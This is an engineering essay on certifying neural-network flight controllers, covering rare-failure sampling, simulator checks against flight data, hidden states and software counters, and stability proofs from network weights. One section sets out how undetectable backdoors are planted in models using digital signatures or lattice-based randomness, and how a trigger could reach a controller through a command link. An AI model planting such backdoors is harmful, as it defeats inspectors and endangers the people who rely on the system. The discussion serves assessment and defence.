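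Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. The assessor draws conditions from a distribution g in which failures are common, instead of the realistic distribution f, and corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

p ≈ (1/n) Σ f(x)/g(x), summed over the runs that fail

Suppose gust strength follows a normal distribution and the aircraft exceeds a limit whenever a gust is more than 5 standard deviations above average. The true probability is 2.9 in 10 million, and estimating it to within about 10 per cent by ordinary sampling takes about 350 million runs. If the assessor instead centres the sampling on gusts 5 standard deviations above average, half the runs fail. The assessor then gives each failure a weight of at most 3.7 in a million to correct for the oversampling, and needs about 570 runs for the same precision.

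This works only if the assessor already knows which conditions cause failures. Suppose the aircraft also fails when a gust is more than 4.5 standard deviations below average, perhaps because the network responds badly to a downdraught. The true probability is then about 13 times the estimate, but the 570 runs will almost certainly include no such gust, so their scatter won't show that the estimate is too low. It is therefore sensible to search for failures first, centre the sampling on every kind found, and state that the estimate leaves out any kind the search missed. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these weighted runs.

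### A proposal to certify rare failures by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes certifying opaque systems by statistics, with the one-in-a-billion target as its example. The authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. The developer then disturbs inputs at random, records the network's highest score for a wrong answer, and fits a normal distribution to these scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would win. Another tool averages the results over many inputs and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can be from the true one:

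n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where n is the number of samples, t is the margin and 1 − α is the confidence. The proposal says that developers can calculate n in advance for a target of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, but gives no figure. With t equal to the target, n is 2.3 billion billion. Simply counting clean runs would need 4.6 billion for the same confidence, which is 500 million times fewer.

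The normal distribution is meant to avoid such counts by extrapolation, but a probability of one in a billion lies 6 standard deviations from the average. A sample of 10,000 scores reaches only about 4, so a test on the sample can't confirm the shape of the curve at 6. If the network behaves quite differently in one case in a million, the sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and the fitted curve could then be a thousand times too optimistic. The proposal acknowledges this danger. Its main evidence of accuracy is that its results match exact counts on small collision-avoidance networks to within 1 per cent, a margin far too coarse for a target of one in a billion.

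The tools would also need adapting to flight control. They assess networks that classify one input at a time, whereas a flight controller fails through a sequence of movements. An assessor could score the robustness of a whole run, but a run's worst value seldom follows a normal distribution.

Its plan for dividing up the risk is more useful. It multiplies how often each condition occurs by the probability of failure in that condition, then adds the results to get the total risk. Suppose an aircraft meets a severe gust once in 10,000 flight hours. Then 3,000 severe gust encounters without a failure would support a claim that such gusts cause at most one failure in 10 million flight hours, and 300,000 would support a claim of one in a billion. The remaining flight hours need their own evidence, and the calculation depends on the estimate of how often severe gusts occur.

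### What 1,000 runs of an F-18 simulation support

Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, combine a neural network with a conventional controller that corrects the network when the error grows. They ran 1,000 simulations of an F-18 starting from random airspeeds, angles and rotation rates, with a target angle of attack of 20 degrees. Most final errors were within half a degree, against a tolerance of 2 degrees. They conclude that the controller "consistently converges".

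The paper doesn't report how many runs missed the tolerance. If none did, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.3 per cent, which is useful for a research controller but far too high for certification. The plots of the motion over time are less informative because they leave out the most extreme tenth of the runs at each moment, where any failures would be.

The bound covers only the conditions varied in the runs. Sayyed and Sinha state that this test did not examine disturbances or errors in the aircraft model. It also used only one target and one trained network. The initial airspeed was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 1,500 feet per second, but in no real fleet are losses of control spread evenly over that range. The 0.3 per cent is therefore a share of the simulated starting points, and the rate among real upsets could be higher or lower.

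### Checking the simulator against flight data

Every bound in this section holds only if the simulator responds as the aircraft does and the random conditions resemble those in service. More runs reduce the sampling error but do not correct errors in the simulator or in the assumed conditions. In the example where the limit lies 5 standard deviations from the average gust, if the real aircraft responds to gusts 10 per cent more strongly than the simulated one, it reaches its limit at about 4.5 standard deviations and the failure probability is nearly ten times higher. The effect is the same if real gusts vary 10 per cent more than assumed.

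Assumptions about service conditions can become operating rules. Weiser halved the usual design gust at low altitude because the aircraft will fly only under close weather surveillance. The results therefore don't cover flights in which the operator ignores the forecast.

*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests learned controllers over 1,000 simulated flights per set of conditions. In one set, control surfaces stick, and in another, a surface jumps to a new angle every 0.2 to 1 second, a fault absent from the training. Without data on how often each fault occurs, an assessor should report the two results separately, since an average would imply a frequency that nobody has measured.

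The simulator needs an especially careful check when the controller is learned, because training may have taught the controller to exploit the simulator's errors. Tests in the same simulator will then repeat those errors. An independently built simulator helps, but only flight data can show which of the two matches the aircraft more closely.

The first check is to feed the simulator the recorded control-surface movements from a flight that engineers did not use to build the model, then compare the simulated motion with the recorded motion. Replaying the surface movements is better than replaying the pilot's commands because feedback from the controller can hide errors in the aircraft model. If the airframe is unstable without the controller, small errors grow quickly, so the comparison has to use short segments.

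The remaining differences should set the range of modelling errors for the next round of simulations. Marquis and colleagues used flight data in this way to set their adversary's limits, but they left flight tests of the learned controller for later.

The second check uses the complete closed loop. Before each test flight, the team runs the simulator to predict a range for quantities such as the peak load factor and the largest elevator speed. If the ranges are meant to contain 90 per cent of results, about 2 of 20 independent flights should fall outside them. If 6 do, the team has good reason to distrust the simulator, because 6 or more would fall outside only about 1 per cent of the time if the simulator were correct.

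Finally, the team checks the assumed conditions by comparing recorded gusts, airspeeds, loadings and command sizes with the distributions in the simulation, and it continues this check in service. If they differ, the team can reweight the old runs, as in importance sampling, provided those runs included enough of the conditions that proved more common than assumed.

These checks test ordinary flight much better than rare events. A hundred flight hours without a failure can only bound the failure rate at about 3 per cent per hour. Close agreement in light turbulence is also little evidence of agreement in a stall or a severe gust, where the aerodynamics differ and the team may have no flight data.

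## What input-output tests cannot establish

More runs and a better simulator strengthen the evidence about any behaviour the tests trigger. But a frozen controller can have faults that don't change its measured responses until they cause harm. These faults may come from a stored value that doesn't show in the output, an input nobody tried, or the way the controller runs on its computer and handles failures. To rule them out, the assessor needs some information about the controller's internals, though usually much less than its full design.

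### An unstable state that tests do not show

A controller with memory is input-output stable if limited inputs always produce limited outputs. It is internally stable if its stored values, called states, die away once the input stops. Anderson explains in *Dynamic Controllers* that for linear systems, internal stability implies input-output stability. However, an input-output stable system can still be internally unstable if the input cannot influence some unstable state, or if that state does not affect the output.

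Consider a controller with the transfer function

C(s) = (s − 1) / ((s − 1)(s + 2))

The factor s − 1 cancels, so every measured frequency response fits 1/(s + 2), a stable lag with a time constant of half a second. The programmer may nevertheless have written the controller as two filters in a row, 1/(s − 1) followed by (s − 1)/(s + 2). If e is the input, u the output, and z and w the two states, the program computes

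ż = z + e

ẇ = z − 2w

u = z − 3w

Combining these gives u̇ = −2u + e, whatever the value of z. The output is therefore correct, but z grows as exp(t) even with no input. If z starts at one millionth, it reaches 1 after 13.8 seconds and 1,000 after 20.7. The output stays correct only because z and 3w grow together and the subtraction cancels their growth.

On a real computer, this cannot last. If the programmer limited z to 1,000, w would keep rising from about 333 towards 500 after z reached the limit. The output would swing from near zero towards −500, most of the way within a second, and send the elevator to its stop. Without the limit, rounding errors would eventually corrupt the output. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven digits, so once z passes 17 million, neighbouring values are 2 apart and the output can be wrong by about 2. z takes about 30 seconds to grow from one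 millionth to that size, so a 20-second test would have missed the problem.

Connecting the controller to the aircraft does not reveal the growing state, because the aircraft responds only to u. If the programmer reverses the order of the filters, the input can no longer excite that state, but the state does appear in the output. A rounding error of one millionth then grows to 0.02 after ten seconds and to 1 after 13.8 seconds, so a ten-second test would probably miss the fault, but a one-minute test would reveal it.

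A cancellation can also occur between the controller and the aircraft. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese give an example in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* in which the response to a command is stable but a disturbance elsewhere in the loop makes the control signal grow without limit. To detect such cases, they add a test signal at the input of each system and record both outputs. The assessor has to check all four responses because an unstable mode may appear in only one of them. This method assumes that neither system has a hidden state of its own, so it would not find z.

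Training is very unlikely to produce such a fault, because two weights would have to cancel exactly. According to Sacramento State course notes, exact cancellation is difficult to achieve and even harder to maintain. If the numerator in the example were s − 1.01, a unit step would add a term to the output that grows to 1 in 5.7 seconds, and an ordinary test would reveal it.

A network can also have a state that input-output tests can miss. A stored value that reaches the output only through one hidden unit does not affect the output until it grows large enough to switch that unit on.

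A software counter does the same thing. The FAA (2015) found that the Boeing 787's generator control units contain a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The units then go into failsafe mode, and the aircraft can lose all its alternating-current power. A counter of hundredths of a second would take about 248 days to reach 2³¹, the first value too large for a signed 32-bit integer. A test of the electrical output on day 247 would have shown nothing unusual.

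For a linear controller, the assessor needs only the matrix that updates the states, because its eigenvalues give the growth rate of every mode, including hidden ones. For other controllers, the assessor needs a list of the stored values, the rule that updates each one, and what happens when it reaches the end of its range. If the supplier won't disclose the rules, recording the stored values through a test port would still reveal both z and the counter, since both grow steadily during ordinary tests.

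### Memory that the controller needs

An authority could avoid these problems by forbidding memory, but some controllers don't work without it. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, Gaudet (2026) trained a recurrent network to steer a simulated interceptor missile. Under ideal conditions, the interceptor passed within 25 centimetres of the target in every run. When Gaudet replaced the recurrent layer with a non-recurrent one, the success rate fell to 6 per cent, and 34 per cent of the runs exceeded the load limit. Gaudet attributes the difference to a recurrent network's ability to form an integrator, which adds up past errors.

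This network is frozen, but its stored values still adjust its response to the conditions it encounters. A test result therefore holds only for histories like the one that preceded the test.

Even if each step offered only two possible readings, one second at 100 steps per second would allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) input histories. An ordinary integrator reduces each history to a single number, and the assessor can test the controller with that number set to several values. A recurrent network may store dozens of values, and an outsider cannot know which combinations can occur in flight. At a minimum, the assessor needs to know how many values the controller stores and how long an input can affect them, and needs a way to set them before a test.

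### Inputs that nobody tried

A controller without memory can still behave differently in a small region of its inputs. Three hidden units are enough to make a narrow spike in the response to one input:

b(x) = [r(x − a) − 2r(x − a − h) + r(x − a − 2h)] / h

where r(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The spike rises to 1 at x = a + h and is zero outside the range from a to a + 2h. With one spike for each of three inputs, a further unit that computes r(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 2) responds only when all three inputs are inside their narrow ranges. The whole trigger takes nine units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. Jansen's network for the Citation has 64 in each.

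If each range covers a thousandth of its input's span, the trigger region is a billionth of the input space. A million random tests have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. But a controller that runs 100 times a second receives a billion inputs in about 2,800 flight hours. If the inputs were spread evenly, a fleet of 100 aircraft flying eight hours a day would meet the trigger every three or four days on average.

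Meeting the trigger is not necessarily dangerous. Jansen's controller can move the elevator by at most 0.2 degrees per step, and if the next reading is outside the region, the network starts correcting the error. Triggers are much more serious in a controller with memory, because a single unusual input can change a stored value and leave the controller in the wrong state for a long time.

In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down west of Learmonth, Western Australia, injuring many people on board. The trigger depended on the history of sensor readings. The flight control computers compared angle-of-attack readings from three sensor units. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB 2011), the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds if one of the two main readings deviated strongly, but they could not correctly handle several spikes 1.2 seconds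 apart. Such spikes from just one sensor unit could produce a nose-down elevator command (ATSB 2011).

Testing had little chance of finding this. Investigators quoted in Australian Aviation said it was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Testing also contributed to the flaw. *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008* explains that the algorithm was a redesign, made after pre-certification flight tests exposed a different problem.

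The algorithm was conventional code that engineers could read, but this did not prevent the accident. It did allow investigators to identify the faulty rule and Airbus to redesign it. With an opaque network, investigators might have found the triggering input without being able to explain its effect or rule out similar inputs.

### Triggers that someone hides on purpose

A deliberate trigger can be much harder to find than an accidental one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, which assign each input to a category, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their setting, a dishonest trainer builds in a backdoor, a secret way to change an input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants.

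One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string of bits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature checker to the network. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the normal answer, while an input with a valid signature in its low-order digits activates the backdoor. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute an input on which the altered network differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An inspector with the weights may notice the checker but still cannot find a working trigger.

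Their other main construction hides a backdoor even from someone who inspects the weights. It applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training does not change. The trainer picks these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Distinguishing it from a truly random distribution would require solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor reveals its key to anyone who sees one altered input alongside the original.

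These theorems rule out a general test that would clear every network, but they do not show that a small flight controller could contain such a backdoor. Three 32-bit readings hold 96 bits, too few for a common type of digital signature that needs 512. Lattice problems are also easy in three dimensions. A controller with memory is more exposed, because it could receive a 512-bit signature in under two seconds by collecting one bit from each of three readings at every step. Sensor noise would scramble those bits, so the attacker would need a digital channel such as the command link. The network would also need to be large enough to check the signature.

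Later work has found limits to what an attacker can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only mislabel training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many correctly labelled examples can learn to recognise it by the same training. So a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the network. In experiments on four language models, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded when the rule was simple and failed when it was cryptographically hard.

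This gives an assessor only limited reassurance. The defender needs the weights and examples of the trigger, which nobody outside the attack is likely to have before something goes wrong. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. And it doesn't cover a dishonest supplier, who can write the weights directly or manipulate the random numbers used in training.

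For a small network without memory, the assessor needs only the weights, because a computer can check whole regions of inputs at once. For larger networks, the assessor needs control over the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. They acknowledge that this works mainly when the trainer supplies only computing power. If the trainer also designs the training, the customer has no agreed procedure to check against.

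### Copies, lost sensors and the flight computer

Aircraft often run several flight computers in parallel and compare their outputs, which protects against a fault in one computer but not against an error they all share. Suppose each of three computers fails independently once in 10,000 hours. The chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. If all three run the same network, and once in a million hours the aircraft meets conditions the network handles badly, all three produce the same wrong output and the comparison finds no disagreement. This shared error is about 33 times as likely as the double failure.

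The Boeing 787's counter shows that identical copies can all fail at once. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power* quotes the FAA's warning that all four of the aircraft's generator control units would go into failsafe mode at the same time, whatever the phase of flight. The first remedy was to switch the power off periodically, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this with new software.

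An assessor therefore has to know whether the computers share weights, code or training data. Training a separate network for each computer helps only partly if the networks all learn the errors of the same simulator. If the networks are recurrent, the assessor also has to know how the computers keep their memories aligned. A computer that restarts in flight begins with empty memory and may disagree with the others even though it is working correctly.

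Losing a sensor also affects a network differently from a linear controller. If the pitch-acceleration reading in Jansen's two-gain controller sticks at zero, one term disappears and the gain on the pitch-rate error stays the same. In a network, the stuck reading can switch hidden units on or off and change the response to the readings that still work. The test team can measure this for each failure it thinks of, but it also needs to know the controller's rules for replacing bad data, including their timing. A tester who didn't know the A330's 1.2-second rule would have had no reason to try spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

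Rounding matters most where the controller adds up its own outputs. Suppose a supplier installs Jansen's network with its output cut to 8 bits, always rounding down. The average error is 0.0008 degrees of elevator per step, but at 100 steps per second the errors add up to 0.08 degrees every second. The loop has to maintain a small steady error to cancel this drift. A test of the original 32-bit network would not reveal the drift, so the assessor needs to know the number formats of the installed version or test that version.

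Most networks perform the same arithmetic for every input, so their computing time hardly varies. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) analyses implicit networks, whose computing time can vary more. Their hidden values must satisfy an equation, which the computer can solve by repeating a calculation until the result settles. Reducing the error to a millionth of its starting value takes about 20 repetitions if each one halves the error, but about 1,375 if each removes only 1 per cent. Such a controller could pass every timing test and still take too long on an untested input, unless the supplier can show an upper limit on the number of repetitions.

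### What a readable structure costs in performance

A designer can avoid much of this by confining the learning to a part of the controller that engineers can check. Gaudet's study measured what this costs. It compared three controllers for the interceptor. The conventional one was a three-loop autopilot, which feeds back acceleration and rotation rate through gains scheduled for the flight condition. In the learned-gains version, a recurrent network continually adjusted those gains within fixed limits. In the free version, a recurrent network commanded the fins directly. Each result below is the percentage of 5,000 simulated runs that passed within 25 centimetres of the target:

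| Condition | Conventional | Learned gains | Free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: no evasion, exact aerodynamic model, no sensor distortion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Evading target, aerodynamic coefficients up to 10% off | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| The same, coefficients up to 40% off | 60 | 70 | 84 |
| Target manoeuvring twice as hard, coefficients up to 10% off | 52 | 53 | 83 |
| New starting conditions and a type of weave absent from training | 58 | 54 | 92 |

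When the coefficients were up to 10 per cent off, the learned gains recovered 10 of the 25 percentage points separating the conventional autopilot from the free network, but they still missed four times as often as the free network. In the last two rows, they did barely better or slightly worse than the conventional autopilot.

Gaudet argues that the learned-gains version could be certified using linear stability margins if the designer limits the adjustments so that every permitted set of gains has enough margin. With six gains per axis, this means checking at least 64 combinations of extreme values at each flight condition, plus some points between them. Gaudet did not calculate any margins, so the limits might need to be tighter, which could reduce performance further. The margins would also apply only to constant gains, whereas the network changes them during flight. Gaudet acknowledges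 that linear margins don't prove the real, nonlinear system stable, and recommends extensive random simulation for any of these controllers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. Gaudet trained the free network in stages, with aerodynamic errors of up to 40 per cent, but trained the learned-gains version only with errors of up to 10 per cent. Some of the gain adjustments also reached their limits, which Gaudet takes as a sign that more tuning might have helped. But the simulation gave the two structured versions perfect roll control, while the free network had to control roll itself. With 5,000 runs per result, sampling error is only about one percentage point, but this excludes variation between training runs.

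The size of the gap is a poor guide to what a passenger aircraft would lose. An interceptor has to hit an evading target, and its final approach is so short that a slow drift in the network's memory has little time to build up. An airliner's controller runs for hours, and the pilots rarely need maximum agility. The three interceptor controllers performed equally well under ideal conditions, and Jansen's high-gain linear controller tracked better than the smoothed network. Gaudet also cites a missile study by Taligatos and colleagues that compared learned gains with direct control and found a trade-off between control effort and overshoot.

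There is some theoretical support for the view that requiring a checkable controller can reduce performance. Calafiore and El Ghaoui report a proof that, for one simple unstable system with hard actuator limits, a neural controller performs better in the long run than any linear controller of finite order. They add that no such claim can hold against nonlinear controllers in general. Their neural controller has no memory, and they derive stability conditions that a computer can check from its weights, so a designer may not have to choose between good performance and a checkable controller. A supplier who claims that only an opaque design performs well enough should have to compare it with a checkable one for the actual aircraft, with equal training and tuning for both.

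### Whether outside limits can replace inside knowledge

A finite number of tests could cover everything a controller might do if its memory is short, its output changes smoothly and it operates within a restricted envelope. Besides the test results, the assessor needs evidence that these conditions hold.

Smoothness is the most powerful of them. Suppose a controller without memory has three inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output never changes by more than 20 times the largest change in any input. The assessor divides each input's range into 200 parts and tests the centre of every cell. That takes 8 million queries, or 22 hours at 100 per second, and gives the output everywhere to within 0.05. The smoothness limit also restricts the effect of the narrow trigger described earlier to at most 0.01. With ten inputs, however, the same grid has about 10²³ cells, which would take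 about three million years to test at a billion queries per second.

Tests cannot establish the limit of 20, because a steeper region may lie between the tested points. Calafiore and El Ghaoui calculate an upper limit from the weights by adding up the absolute strength of every path through the network. The supplier could provide this one number, with an independent check, and keep the weights secret.

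An assessor can also smooth the controller's output from outside by averaging it over many slightly altered copies of each input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralises backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, even in a maliciously designed network. It does not protect against changes much larger than the alterations used in the averaging, and making those alterations larger reduces the output's accuracy. In a flight controller, the averaging would also weaken any sharp response that the aircraft needs.

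A controller with bounded memory can still have too many possible input histories to test. If it has three inputs and stores only the last second of data, at 100 steps per second, its output depends on 300 numbers, far too many for a grid. The A330's rule had a memory of just 1.2 seconds. Tests also cannot confirm the bound, since no test shorter than 248 days would have exposed the 787's counter. A forced restart before every flight limits the controller's history to a single flight, provided it clears every stored value. The FAA's first remedy for the 787 used restarts in this way.

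Restricting the envelope reduces the number of conditions to test, but a trigger may still lie inside the restricted envelope. A failed sensor can also send readings that no permitted flight would produce. The assessor can require a simple limiter that clips each reading to its physical range before it reaches the controller. This limits the size of the readings but not their timing, so spikes 1.2 seconds apart could still get through.

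A verified smoothness limit and an input limiter can replace nearly all other internal knowledge of how a controller's output depends on its inputs if the controller has three inputs and no memory. They are not enough for a recurrent controller with ten inputs, so the assessor needs either the weights or a separate monitor that limits the harm the controller can do.

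## Proving stability and margins from the network's weights

An assessor who has the network's weights and a model of the aircraft can prove that the closed loop is stable from every state in a region, which no number of test runs can do. The assessor doesn't have to understand the weights, because the proof only uses them as numbers in a calculation. The proof applies only to the model, so checking the simulator against flight data still matters.

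### A quantity that falls along every trajectory

Most of these proofs use a Lyapunov function. This is a formula V that assigns a number to every state of the closed loop, is zero at the steady condition and positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. The energy of a pendulum behaves much like this, because friction drains it until the pendulum comes to rest. The engineer only has to show that V falls at each state, without solving the equations of motion.

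In the pitch loop from the margin tests, a network f corrects a pitch error e at a slope of 5 per second for small errors and 20 for larger ones. Without delay, the error changes at the rate −f(e), so V = e² changes at the rate −2e f(e). Because f(e) has the same sign as e and is always at least 5 times its size, V falls at a rate of at least 10e². The error therefore takes at most 0.14 seconds to halve, from any starting value. The proof covers only the loop without delay, so it is consistent with the test in which the same loop became unstable at one operating point with a delay of 0.079 seconds.

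A proof of stability needs all three conditions on V. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state doubles at every step, with V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5. When the state moves from 0.1 to 0.2, V falls from 3.18 to 3.14. This V has a peak at zero, where it should have its minimum, so its decrease does not show that the system is stable.

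If the controller has memory, V must depend on the stored values as well as the aircraft's motion. No Lyapunov function exists for a loop with a hidden growing state, like z in the previous section, so this kind of proof cannot wrongly certify such a loop as stable.

Many loops are stable only from some starting states. In another example from Detailleur and colleagues, one state grows by 5 per cent per step and the control input can remove at most 0.1 per step. Once that state reaches 2, no controller can bring it back. For such loops, the proof has to establish a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system always returns. Engineers usually define this set as all states where V is below some value ρ. If V falls everywhere inside, no trajectory can cross the boundary.

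### Replacing each activation with a sector

A network is hard to analyse because of its activation functions, which turn each hidden unit's weighted sum v into its output w. Everything else is multiplication and addition. The two most common activations, ReLU (which passes positive values and blocks negative ones) and tanh (which flattens out towards ±1), always return a value between 0 and v. This gives the inequality

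w (v − w) ≥ 0

For example, when v = 2, tanh gives w = 0.96, and the product is about 1. Engineers call this a sector bound because the function's graph lies in the wedge between the lines w = 0 and w = v.

The next step is to move all the activations into a separate block. The rest of the controller is then linear, and joining it to a linear model of the aircraft gives one linear system connected to a list of simple nonlinearities. Jansen's network would add 128 nonlinearities to the list. An elevator limit can go on the same list, since a limiter also returns a value between 0 and its input.

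An older method treats the whole network as a single block. In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) bound the slope from each input of the network to each output and prove stability for every controller within those bounds. They tried it on simulated formation flight and on frequency control in a power grid. As with the smoothness limit, the supplier could disclose these bounds without revealing the weights. However, the method requires the linear part of the plant (the system under control) to be stable without the controller, which rules out many fighters.

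### The disk margin

So far, the proof assumes an exact model. The disk margin, which measures how much the gain and phase can change together, allows for errors in it. In the symmetric case, which treats increases and decreases of gain alike, the controller's command is multiplied by

f = (2 + δ) / (2 − δ)

where δ is any complex number smaller than α in size. The size of f is the change in gain and its angle is the change in phase. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop remains stable.

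If δ is real, only the gain changes, by a factor of up to (2 + α)/(2 − α) or down to the inverse of this. If δ is imaginary, only the phase changes, by up to 2 arctan(α/2). Some values are:

| α | Guaranteed gain factors | In decibels | Guaranteed phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.353 | 0.70 to 1.43 | ±3.1 | ±20° |
| 0.667 | 0.50 to 2.00 | ±6.0 | ±36.9° |
| 0.83 | 0.41 to 2.42 | ±7.7 | ±45° |
| 1.155 | 0.27 to 3.73 | ±11.4 | ±60° |

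A disk margin of 2/3 therefore guarantees the usual 6 decibels of gain margin, but only 37 degrees of phase margin instead of the usual 45. An applicant who wants to prove both with one number has to show a disk margin of 0.83. A loop with a smaller disk margin may still meet both requirements separately, because the table gives only guaranteed minimums.

The disk margin also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. With a disk margin of 2/3, the loop still tolerates 30 degrees of phase change when its gain is 50 per cent too high. The loop from Seiler and colleagues that passed separate tests of gain and phase, but failed when both changed slightly, has a disk margin of at most 0.13.

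These formulas assume a linear loop. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) extends the definition to neural networks by replacing the number δ with an unknown device. The device may be nonlinear or change with time, but the energy of its output must stay below α² times the energy of its input. The controller has a disk margin of α if the loop is stable with every such device. Each actuator gets its own device, so the margin also covers errors on several control surfaces at once.

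### From constraints to a matrix inequality

For an aircraft with one control input, their proof for the symmetric case goes as follows:

1. Write the aircraft as a linear model, and the network as a linear system with its activations in a separate block.
2. Insert the unknown device between controller and aircraft. If the controller commands ũ, the device receives v₀ = ũ + w₀/2 and returns w₀, and the aircraft receives ũ + w₀.
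3. Write the device's energy limit as a constraint. The integral of α²v₀² − w₀², from the start to any later time, cannot be negative.
4. Write the sector bound wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0 for every activation.
5. Take V = xᵀXx, a weighted sum of squares and products of the states x, which include the controller's stored values. Look for weights X that make V positive, and for multipliers λ that are zero or more, such that for all x and w

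V̇ + λ₀ (α²v₀² − w₀²) + Σ 2λᵢ wᵢ (vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0

The terms added to V̇ have a nonnegative integral over any period, so V never exceeds its starting value. If the inequality holds with some slack, the motion also decays.

A case with one activation shows what the multipliers do. Suppose ẋ = −x + 0.5w, where w is the activation's response to x, and choose V = x². Then V̇ = −2x² + xw, which would be positive if w were three times x. The sector bound rules that out, and adding 2w(x − w) builds this fact into the sum:

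−2x² + 3xw − 2w² = −2(x − 0.75w)² − 0.875w²

The right-hand side is never positive, so V never rises, whichever function in the sector the activation happens to be.

With more states and units, the left-hand side of the inequality in step 5 is still a quadratic expression, and a computer can write it as a matrix. The inequality holds if the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The matrix depends linearly on X and the multipliers, so finding values that meet this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation that standard software solves reliably at moderate sizes. For Jansen's network, the matrix would have about 135 rows, which is small for such software.

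For a frozen controller, the assessor can find the largest certifiable margin by bisection, repeating the calculation with different values of α. The supplier can also do this search and give X and the multipliers to the authority, which can check them with one eigenvalue calculation in its own software. The check should use the weights as installed, after any rounding.

### Training a controller that keeps its certificate

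Junnarkar and colleagues make the margin part of the training, which alternates between two steps. A reinforcement-learning step changes the weights to raise the reward, and the program then tries to certify the new weights. If that fails, the program projects the controller, replacing it with a nearby one that has a certificate, before training continues.

Finding the nearest certifiable controller directly is intractable because the inequality contains products of the weights and the entries of X. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore hold the multiplier for the unknown device fixed and solve the problem in new variables that remove these products. This gives an X and activation multipliers for which certified controllers exist. With these values fixed, a second optimisation finds the certified controller closest to the one produced by training.

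Their test was a simulated cart that has to bring a flexible upright rod, one metre long, to rest at a set position. The controller measures only the position of the rod's tip and pushes the cart with up to 20 newtons. The network has 16 tanh units and two stored values, so the certificate consists of just 27 numbers, and the matrix has 21 rows. They required a disk margin of 0.353 and trained each type of controller three times. The reward favours small motions and small forces, with a maximum of 4,000:

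| Controller | Certified disk margin | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, unconstrained | None | About 3,000 |
| Recurrent network, unconstrained | None | About 3,000 |
| Recurrent network, certified | 0.353 | About 2,250 |
| Linear controller, certified | 0.353 | About 1,500 |

The certified network's reward is halfway between those of the linear controller and the unconstrained networks. As with Gaudet's interceptor, using a structure that engineers can check reduces performance somewhat. Junnarkar and colleagues give no margins for the unconstrained networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much robustness the certified network gains for its lower reward. The required margin of 3 decibels and 20 degrees is also low for an aircraft. It matches the weakest entry in the military table, which applies to very slow motions at the limit airspeed.

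Junnarkar and colleagues certified the margin for a rigid rod with two states but ran the simulations with the flexible rod, which has four. Given the masses in their flexible model, the tip first moves backwards when the cart is pushed forwards, whereas a rigid rod moves forwards at once. For fast motions the two models therefore differ by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, far more than the certified 20 degrees. The proof does not cover the good results with the flexible rod, which come only from simulation. The rigid model also omits the force limit. The margin covers this limit only while the controller commands less than about 29 newtons, because above that the cart receives less than 70 per cent of the command. An assessor should check which model a certificate uses and whether the margin covers the differences between that model and the aircraft.

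### Where the certificate falls short

The method works only if the plant is linear or its nonlinear parts also satisfy quadratic constraints. For an aircraft, this usually means a separate certificate for each flight condition. Certificates at two speeds do not prove stability while the aircraft accelerates from one to the other, and gain scheduling has the same weakness.

Delay needs separate treatment because a loop with a neural network has no single crossover frequency from which to calculate the delay margin. A delay of 0.1 seconds causes 20 degrees of lag at 3.5 radians per second and more at higher frequencies, so a disk margin of 0.353 does not cover it. The assessor can add the delay to the aircraft model before computing the certificate, or measure the delay margin by experiment.

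Junnarkar and colleagues also exclude biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums, because a bias could shift the steady condition. Jansen's network has 129 biases. Calafiore and El Ghaoui remove this restriction by comparing each trajectory with the steady one. They replace the sector bound with a limit on the activation's slope between any two points, and the same matrix inequality then applies to the differences between the trajectories. This version also suits an aircraft with a steady disturbance, such as the partly extended flap that moved the pitch loop into a steeper region.

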